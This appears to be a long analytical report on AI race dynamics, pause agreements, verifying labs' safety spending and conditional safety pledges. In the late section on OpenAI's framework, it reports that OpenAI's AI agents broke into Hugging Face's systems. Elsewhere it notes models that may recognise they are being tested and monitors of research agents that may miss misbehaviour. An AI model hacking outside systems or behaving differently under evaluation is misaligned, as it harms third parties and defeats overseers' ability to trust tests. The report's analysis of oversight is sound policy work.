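Whether rivals slow down or speed up after one lab makes a small cut depends on the size of the prize for winning. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. The baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't respond to a very small cut by one lab. Nobody has measured the actual ratio, so a pledge to slow down could make rivals slightly more careful or slightly less.

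### When a foreign rival keeps racing

The figures so far leave out foreign competition. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower country is six months behind the leader and keeps racing. If the leader limited research to 0.06%, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The best constant limit that keeps the leader ahead is 2.5%, which lowers global risk from 80% to 57%. A 25% safety share, with research unchanged, also lowers it to 57%. Combining a 25% safety share with a 5% research limit lowers it to 41%.

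These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's systems. If the follower's project stays dangerous until it also finishes, the risk is 99% with no restraint or with the safety share alone, 83% with the speed limit, and 86% with the combination. A domestic rule on safety spending can't protect a country from a rival that doesn't follow it, which is the argument for an agreement between the two.

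### How monitoring pays for itself in a pause

The agreement game has four stages:

1. The leader proposes how intensively the two countries will monitor each other, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one advances, monitoring may reveal this in time, and the other country can then restart its own programme or keep waiting.

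Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and *w* the number of months during which a response would still be in time. The chance of catching a breach soon enough is 1 − exp(−*mw*). With the payoffs given earlier for this game, deterrence requires a chance of about 32%, so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring, in the same units as the payoffs. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to it than a race, so it will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if

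0.383/*w* ≤ 0.056,

which requires a response time of at least 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the response time is 12 months, and *m* must be about 0.032 to deter a secret programme, even though monitoring at that level would take 31 months on average to find one. This monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the pause.

Growing compute shortens the response time during the pause. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much compute as at the start, so a secret programme could run its own research four times as fast at the same level of capability. By month 18.9, the necessary monitoring offsets the full 1.5 that each country gains from the pause.

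Matched safety research delays that date. The follower normally builds safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. Suppose the agreement requires it to keep up, inspectors verify that it does, and the requirement lapses if either side breaks the pause. In the physical model, this lowers the risk over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk under cooperation, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking the agreement then becomes less tempting, and both countries will give up more to protect it.

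| Terms of the agreement | Response time needed | Last date the pause can be supported |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Verified matched safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.8 months | Never |

The 31.8-month figure comes from halving the monitoring cost alone, without matched safety research. The game stops applying at that date, but cooperation does not break down. Only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause remain, which is as long as the follower would need to catch up, so a later breach would not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. For the same reason, adding matched safety research would not move the date.

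Gan calculates that the gain from this term disappears if verifying safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. The extra cost may be well below that if the inspectors who check for capability research can also check the safety programme.

### How the results change with the assumptions

The figures for competing labs depend on an assumption about how hard the labs race. Gan assumes they put 50% of their compute into capability research, then sets the value of a head start so that 50% is their best choice. At the fitted value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. The model therefore cannot be evidence that real labs race this hard or that a head start is worth this much.

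A 50% research share is not an equilibrium, however much a head start is worth, if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, or if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%. The same is true if more than about 79% of the full-speed hazard comes from having dangerous models in use rather than from building stronger ones.

The lower limit of 11.8% on full-speed risk matters because surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than such estimates because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. But someone who thinks the risk is under 11.8% even given such a takeoff can't use the fitted race. At that level of risk, labs would go beyond a 50% research share even without a prize for speed, because they prefer earlier payoffs and each bears only a third of the hazard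 it adds.

The labs can still race when the fit fails. If Gan keeps the value of a head start at its baseline and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, the labs race harder and put 95% of their compute into research. With a 36-month takeoff, they put in 33% and the risk is 66%. In both cases they go much faster than the common limit would allow.

It is less certain how much of the gap is due to the contest for the prize. In the baseline, making the prize independent of speed removes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit, and the share ranges from 69% to 96% across Gan's one-at-a-time checks. But if each lab first has to bear all the hazard it creates, then removing the contest eliminates only 39% of the baseline difference. Averaged over the two possible orders of these changes, the contest's share is 65% when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

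The benefit of any safety budget depends most directly on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that in units of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers the extreme case where safety research produces no useful knowledge. A 25% safety share then leaves the risk unchanged, but limiting capability research to 7.7% raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because labs spend longer with dangerous models without learning anything useful. A safety share is therefore the less risky rule if safety research might fail, although it still takes compute away from customers.

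The pause agreement's end date varies with the assumptions, but in every variation Gan reports that starts with any time to respond, less time remains after two years. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the baseline end date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the leader could also break out secretly, and a year's worth of full-speed progress would be decisive, it moves to month 12.4. Doubling the length of the takeoff barely changes the end date.

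A larger problem is that the 18.9-month figure assumes a lower risk than the scenario implies. If a race carries the scenario's 80% risk instead of the game's 40%, the leader's threat to restart is not believable at first, and the pause can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less to both countries. They would therefore pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

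## Can safety spending be measured and verified?

In Gan's model, when a lab puts 25% of its compute into safety research, nobody disputes the figure or what counts towards it. Real developers decide for themselves what to call safety work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. A rival that wanted to match this share would need to know what Anthropic counted and whether it counted correctly.

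### What could be counted

An observer could try to count the money, staff time or compute that a lab puts into safety, or the time it loses by holding back a model. The observer could instead look at results.

| Measure | Who can observe it | How easily a lab can relabel it | How well it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The company and its auditors | Easily, since accounts need no line for safety | Loosely |
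| Staff | The company, and outsiders roughly | Easily, by renaming teams | Loosely, and less as AI does more research |
| Compute | The company, and cloud providers in part | The total is hard to disguise, but its purpose isn't | Loosely |
| Time before release | The company; rivals see only release dates | Easily, since any delay can pass for caution | Better, if the lab uses the time for safety work |
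| Results | Anyone with access to the model | Less easily, though a lab can pick its tests | Best in principle, if the tests are sound |

Company accounts don't sort spending by whether it lowers the chance of disaster. This makes safety spending difficult to measure, even though money looks like the easiest thing to verify because companies already pay outsiders to check their accounts. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Yet the draft prospectus for its planned share sale gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and described the returns on safety investments as unclear. Amazon's safety framework, quoted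 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the company's investments in research awards, university partnerships and an in-house laboratory without giving amounts.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI takes over AI research. Several would also help measure safety effort, including the number of researchers, how they divide their time, and what a company uses its compute for. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, but measuring how researchers spend their time would require tracking software or something similar. They warn that no single metric is enough.

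Headcount becomes a weaker measure of safety effort as AI does more of the work. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Two labs with safety teams of the same size could do very different amounts of safety work if one team had far more agents than the other.

Measuring safety effort by compute misses work that needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A lab could therefore give safety research a fifth of its compute and still assign its best researchers to capability work. Anthropic also cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power (Business Today,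 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026), so a lab that devotes a low share of its compute to safety may still be making a substantial effort.

Safety effort can take the form of lost time, which budgets can miss. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked another company's systems. In both cases the evidence is the company's own account, and a delay counts as safety effort only if the lab would otherwise have gone ahead.

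Results come closest to what everyone cares about, but they are hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions its research and engineering agents made. A rate that low could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes plans to measure how effective such automated monitors are. Tests of the models themselves are also hard to interpret because a model may know that it is being tested, which Anthropic's draft prospectus calls a "significant limitation". A model can also pass a safety test because it is too weak to do harm, so a pass is weak evidence of how hard its developer worked on safety.

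### What the published share includes

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Reuters reports a safety share of 12% for research that AI carries out itself. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it classified compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. One week may also be unrepresentative, since a lab may do much of its safety testing just before it releases a model.

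The meaning of the 6% figure depends as much on its base as on the week measured. The base is research compute, which excludes serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, or about two thirds. If safety took 6% of that amount throughout the six months, it cost roughly $360 million, or about 4% of the whole bill. Both results are rough because the categories in the accounts may not match those in Anthropic's measurement.

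Proposals and pledges measure safety's share against other totals. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors that at least a third of AI research and development spending, which would include salaries, should go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Neither figure can be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, and two labs that agreed to match each other's "safety share" could each choose the total that suited them.

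The reports also describe the category differently. Ghaffary says that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which sounds like watching agents at work, while Reuters refers to safety work in general. A reader of one report could think Anthropic was spending much more on monitoring, and on a much larger base, than a reader of the other would.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

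Suppose a lab spends 6% of its research compute on work that only improves safety, 14% on work that improves safety and capability equally, and 80% on work that only improves capability. Under Anthropic's rule, the lab's safety share is 6%. The share rises to 13% if the lab counts half of the mixed work as safety, and to 20% if it counts all of it. The lab could therefore meet a 20% requirement just by changing its counting rule.

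Much ordinary AI research is mixed in this way. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product. Some work changes category later, as when engineers use an error-detection method to train a more capable model. Under Anthropic's rule, mixed work can't inflate the safety share, but someone still has to judge whether each project serves both aims equally or leans toward one. If a project that is 55% about safety counts in full and one that is 50% about safety counts for nothing, researchers have a reason to describe evenly mixed projects as mostly about safety.

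A stricter definition wouldn't solve this, because people want the figure for different purposes. Someone worried about disaster wants to know how much the work reduces risk, and mixed work can reduce it a lot. A rival deciding whether it can risk being careful wants to know how much the work has slowed the lab down, and mixed work may not have slowed it at all. In the earlier example in which only the winner's safety counts, A's care helps B because it slows A down. If A's safety work also made its models more capable, B would be under as much pressure as before, however large A's safety budget was.

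Gan's calculations suggest that a rule is harder to set in advance when safety work also advances capability. If it doesn't, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research is. If it does, the loss depends on how much safety work advances capability, and the regulator may need to learn that before setting the rule.

### When labs are rewarded for the part that shows

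In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed employees who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Because teachers have limited time, they would spend more of it on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, even though nobody wants less of this unmeasured work.

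An invented example shows how this could affect a lab. Let *m* be the compute it spends on safety tests, which an auditor can measure, and *u* the effort it puts into fixing the problems that the tests reveal, which an auditor can't. Both draw on the same staff and budget. The lab's payoff is

*m* + *u* − (*m*² + *u*²)/2 − (*m* + *u*)²/2 + *rm*.

The first three terms are the lab's own benefit from the two kinds of work, the next is their joint cost, and *r* is the reward for each unit of measured testing. The reward might be a regulator's approval or a matching contribution from a rival. The lab does best with *m* = (1 + 2*r*)/3 and *u* = (1 − *r*)/3, so a higher reward reduces the effort put into fixing problems.

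Suppose that protection is the product of *m* and *u*, since finding problems is useless if nobody fixes them.

| Reward, *r* | Testing, *m* | Fixing, *u* | Total effort | Protection, *m* × *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A small reward for measured safety work increases protection, but a large one reduces it. At a reward of 1, the lab does three times as much measured work as it would without a reward, and gets no protection from it. An observer who saw only the measured work, or even the total of measured and unmeasured work, would think the lab had become much safer. If the two kinds of work were independent, so that protection depended on their sum, the reward would increase protection at every level in the table. The danger therefore depends on whether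 the unmeasured work is essential.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when some important tasks can't be measured, an employer may do best to offer weak rewards, or none, for the task that can. They also suggested giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A lab could apply the second idea by giving the team that decides whether a model is ready for release a separate staff and budget that the testing team couldn't use. The first idea implies a modest matching rate for a matching commitment. Two labs that match each other's testing compute one for one would each have a strong reason to do more testing, and each might take the effort from work that the other can't see.

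### What records and machines can show

To verify a lab's safety share, an outsider has to establish that the lab has declared all its compute, that the declared jobs ran as described, and that the jobs labelled as safety were really safety work. The technical literature is mostly about the first two.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check how states use AI chips. Three rely on hardware. Security features built into the chips could log the chips' activity. Separate devices could intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with what the owner declared. Sensors could record physical quantities such as power use, so that inspectors could estimate a data centre's total computing and check whether the declared jobs add up to it. The other three rely on people, through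 whistleblowing, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

These methods could show that a declared safety experiment used the chips and hours that a lab claimed. They could also reveal undeclared computing, which matters because hidden capability research lowers the true safety share. If a lab declares 100 units of compute and spends 10 of them on safety, its declared share is 10%. If it also spends 50 undeclared units on capability research, its true share is 6.7%, even though every record of its safety work is accurate.

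However, inspectors can't tell from a power meter why someone ran an experiment. Cloud providers can often distinguish training a model from running one, but safety research and capability research involve both. A team that trains a deceptive model to study how to detect deception may use chips in much the same way as a team that trains a product. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read the code, the research plan or the results. Baker and colleagues include such checks on models, data and code in their framework, but they leave it to others to decide which technical rules reduce risk.

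Their methods also apply to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months, and the hardware methods need substantial research before they could withstand someone determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has similarly limited aims. It examines how to locate AI compute, how to verify that known compute isn't running a large training job, and how to authenticate tests of a model. A lab could pass all three checks without spending anything on safety. The paper uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for a more direct safety requirement because the field's understanding of AI safety is still underdeveloped.

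Company accounts are less precise about individual experiments but carry more legal weight. A false statement in a share prospectus can expose a company and its directors to lawsuits, so a safety figure there would be more credible than one in a blog post. Someone would first have to define safety spending, as accountants have done for general research spending. Even then, companies might ask to withhold the figure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public filing blacks out the total it has committed to spend on computing.

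### What staff can reveal

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Several would also help verify a lab's safety share. That task is different because inspectors must classify all of the lab's research, while enforcing a ban requires finding only one forbidden project.

Whistleblowers may be better at exposing a broken spending promise than a secret project. The people who run a secret project have chosen to take part in it, but a safety team that doesn't get its promised compute has good reason to notice and object. Scher suggests anonymous channels, protection from retaliation and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But such a programme needs a binding rule to enforce. If a lab has only said that it intends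 to spend a certain share on safety, an employee who reveals that the share has fallen may have no legal protection, and there may be no penalty to fund a reward. If the team is small, the lab may also be able to guess who reported it.

A company could instead ask several employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that it has kept to its rules. Scher models this on the US law that makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. The method is cheap, and having several people sign means more of them would have to lie to hide a violation, but Scher doubts that it would work against a highly competent adversary.

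Automation can make safety effort both harder and easier to verify. A lab that replaces researchers with AI agents has fewer people who could report a breach. But Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and that companies can monitor agents continuously in ways that people would not accept. If agents take over most safety research, an auditor who can trust the logs may be able to follow the work in much more detail than timesheets would allow.

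### Evaluators inside the company

An inspector who works inside a lab could read the plans and question the staff. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that accompanied its compute figures. The evaluators would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the division of compute.

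Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Since 1978 it has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country. These inspectors work for a government body that can shut a plant down, while evaluators in an AI company need the company's invitation unless a law or contract gives them access.

Evaluators could check a lab's safety labels without reading every job. If a lab has wrongly labelled 10% of its safety jobs, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong label. Honest disagreement is a harder problem. If the evaluator would dispute one in 20 of the labels that a scrupulous lab assigned, a sample of 30 from that lab has a 79% chance of producing at least one dispute. A larger sample makes it easier to tell the two labs apart. Among 300 jobs, the evaluator would dispute about 15 labels at the scrupulous lab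 and about 44 at the first lab, where it would dispute the 30 wrong labels and one in 20 of the rest. (A real audit would give more weight to jobs that used more compute.) This method works when disagreements are scattered mistakes, but checking more jobs won't resolve a disagreement over how to define safety research.

METR's reviews of an Anthropic risk report show that outside reviewers can get a company to describe its evidence more fully, but can't make up for evidence that it didn't collect. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the company's models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. METR's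 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. It no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence, but still recommended a better survey with a larger sample. Reviewers would face the same difficulty with any estimate of safety effort that relied on asking researchers how they spend their time.

Evaluators also have to remain independent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments and evaluations, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A reviewer that needs continued access may hesitate to publish a damaging finding. Using several organisations, as Anthropic proposes, reduces this risk if they can report separately.

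So far, METR's proposals concern danger rather than safety spending. They cover whether models are misaligned, whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating the company's research. This information is more useful than spending figures for judging how risky a lab is. It is less useful to a rival that has promised to match the lab's safety effort, because a lab could look dangerous despite working hard on safety, or look safe because its models are less advanced.

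### Can a lab be open without giving away its secrets?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2020 article that arms control is rare because each side must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. They found this problem in the Cold War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War.

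Gan's pause game counts only the resources that monitoring uses and, as Gan acknowledges, leaves out the harm from exposing secrets. Adding that harm to the game gives a rough idea of how much it might matter. At the start of the pause, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 0.86 to monitoring, for a net gain of 0.64. If inspections also exposed secrets worth more than 0.64, a country would refuse to take part. A loss of only 0.5, suffered whether or not the country keeps its word, would leave 1.0 to cover monitoring. The agreement would then work only while the follower needed at least 10.3 months to catch up, compared with 6.9 months in the original game. The follower's catch-up time falls below 10.3 months within the first year, so the pause would fail by then, when it could otherwise have lasted almost 19 months.

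Verification probably conflicts with secrecy more for safety spending than for a limit on chips. An inspector can count chips without learning what the lab uses them for. To tell safety research from capability research, an inspector has to read the research, which contains unpublished methods that are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Some safety work, such as a list of ways to get past a model's safeguards, is itself sensitive.

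A confidential inspector could read all of this and tell rivals only whether the lab had met its target. Scher describes a version in which an AI system reviews a company's code and reports only the findings that bear on compliance. Human inspectors would never see the code, but they would need proof that the system had reviewed all of it and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the system. Baker and colleagues propose using devices that both sides have examined and small computing clusters that both sides guard. Many of these technologies don't exist yet or have had no serious testing.

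Even a perfectly discreet inspector has to tell labs something about their rivals' safety spending, and how much depends on the agreement. For a common minimum, the inspector only needs to report whether each lab meets it. A matching commitment requires more detail, because a lab that learns only that its rival spends more than 10% can't tell whether to spend 11% or 30%. The inspector could report a range, such as 10% to 15%, or calculate the required match and tell each lab only how much it must spend. But a lab that knows the matching rule can work out its rival's spending from that amount.

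Combined figures have a similar weakness. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report some measures confidentially to governments, which might publish industry totals. If only two labs report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. If five report, the total hides each lab's share, so nobody outside the government can tell which lab has cut its safety budget, and rivals can't respond to the cut.

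Confidential inspection therefore seems workable between companies in one country, where a regulator can order access, punish leaks and act on a breach without telling competitors the details. Rival states, however, have no authority above them, and each has to trust that an inspector isn't working for the other. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have agreed to allow inspections of any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever used the power to demand one.

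## What have AI companies promised on condition that others act?

AI companies have made several promises that depend on what their rivals do. Most concern safeguards or a pause, so a rival would have to observe something other than a safety budget. The table also includes two promises without a formal condition: OpenAI's compute pledge, because it names an amount of safety spending, and the White House Accord, because six companies signed it together.

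| Promise | Condition | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with another project and help it | The project is safety-conscious and close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first | Whether OpenAI still competes, but not whether a project qualifies |
| OpenAI, 2023: give 20% of the compute it had secured to one safety problem | None | Very little without the company's records |
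| Google DeepMind, 2025: protect models that reach dangerous capabilities | May depend on whether others adopt similar protections | What other companies publish |
| OpenAI, 2025: keep safeguards at a set level | May lower them if a rival's are weaker | Whether OpenAI announces a change |
| Anthropic, 2026: pause if safeguards are inadequate | Only with a significant lead | Released models, but not internal ones |
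| OpenAI, 2026: host embedded evaluators | Made to match Anthropic's commitment | Whether evaluators are in place |
| Six companies, 2026: controls and audits | None | Whether each company has hired an auditor |

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

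OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between budget meetings. The six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

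One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The method matters because AI companies' compute grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and that its compute doubled every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 | Share over four years |
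|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the reading in the last row, though a casual reader might understand the pledge that way. On two of the other readings, OpenAI could keep its promise by using little more than 1% of its compute over the period.

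Outsiders had no way to find out the true share, so US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to deliver the 20% or, failing that, what percentage it was giving to safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also described the commitment as company-wide in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

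The 2023 announcement partly supports this account, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI promised the compute for controlling superintelligent AI, and said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer. If all safety work counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitored. That monitoring would clearly count as company-wide safety work, but it might not count under the original wording.

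The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could deliver most of the compute at the end, so nobody can yet show that it has broken the literal promise. The pledge was also too vague for a rival to match, because a rival in 2024 would not have known how much compute OpenAI owed that year or what work counted.

### A promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents this clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that gives the company better incentives.

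In theory, the clause rewards a leader for being careful. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a small lead cuts back on safety because the runner-up would otherwise overtake it. If the runner-up dropped out whenever the leader was careful enough, the leader could choose full safety without being overtaken. But the leader would have to rely on its competitor to judge that the leader's project was safe enough and close enough to success, and it would keep racing if it doubted that judgement.

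*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, doesn't repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could lead to a joint pause, but Altman doesn't specify what would trigger one or require OpenAI to give up its own project. He also writes that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change. The Charter was still on the company's website in June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers the older promise to be in force.

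### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, is a set of if-then pledges with an exception in case rivals are careless. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development.

The exception applies if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise risk worldwide and limit what its own caution could achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has done this, it may lower its safeguards, as long as the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.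 Fortune (2025) reports criticism of a shorter statement of the policy, in which OpenAI wrote only that it "may adjust" its requirements.

An exception like this can protect a high standard or permit a lower one. Suppose lab A has pledged full safety in the earlier example, where only the winner's safety counts.

| What happens | Safety of A and B | Payoffs of A and B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
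| B cuts its safety, and A doesn't respond | 1, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.56 | 19% |
| B cuts its safety, and A drops to B's level | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.375, 0.375 | 25% |
| B expects A to respond, so it doesn't cut | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0% |

If B is certain that A will immediately cut safety in response, B gains nothing from cutting first, and both labs stay fully safe. But if B cuts anyway, perhaps because it doubts that A will notice, the exception that lets A follow raises the chance of disaster from 19% to 25%.

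OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that increase, but it also makes the exception a weaker deterrent. In the example, A could drop to B's level without adding to the risk only if B's safety were 0.5 or less, because B would then win every time against a fully safe A. B could therefore cut its safety to 0.75, and the condition would not allow A to respond. The condition's effect in practice depends on what OpenAI considers a "meaningful" increase.

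Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a broader exception than OpenAI's, which requires a specific rival with weaker safeguards. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind recommends its protective measures to the whole industry, because some of them achieve little unless everyone adopts them. It adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures, so it could cite a general lack of progress across the field as a reason not to adopt them.

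Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a condition based on a lead fails when the race is close. Suppose two labs would each pause only with a six-month lead, and they are three months apart. Neither will pause, however dangerous their models are, even if both would prefer a joint pause to a race. A lab that can't see its rivals' internal models may also underestimate its lead and keep going when its own policy required a pause.

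A promise to pause "if our closest competitors also pause" would avoid this problem because it depends on what rivals do instead of how far behind they are. But the labs would then need to verify each other's pauses, whereas they can at least roughly estimate a lead from released models.

### What OpenAI did when a model crossed the line

OpenAI had to apply its framework to a real case in the summer of 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical hacking capabilities.

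OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and tightened security around its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the same steps, also based on the company's account. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

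OpenAI writes that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not make these steps conditional on what its rivals did. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and described this as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

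It is harder to tell how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI paused some work immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it had made any finding about Astra, and might have done so without a published policy. Other measures are easier to attribute to the framework. OpenAI says its decision that Astra might be Critical led it to require monitoring whenever the model used tools, not only during training and testing.

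In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on August 18, 11 days after finding that Astra might have reached that level, the company still described the update as future work.

### From "if others do" to a joint agreement

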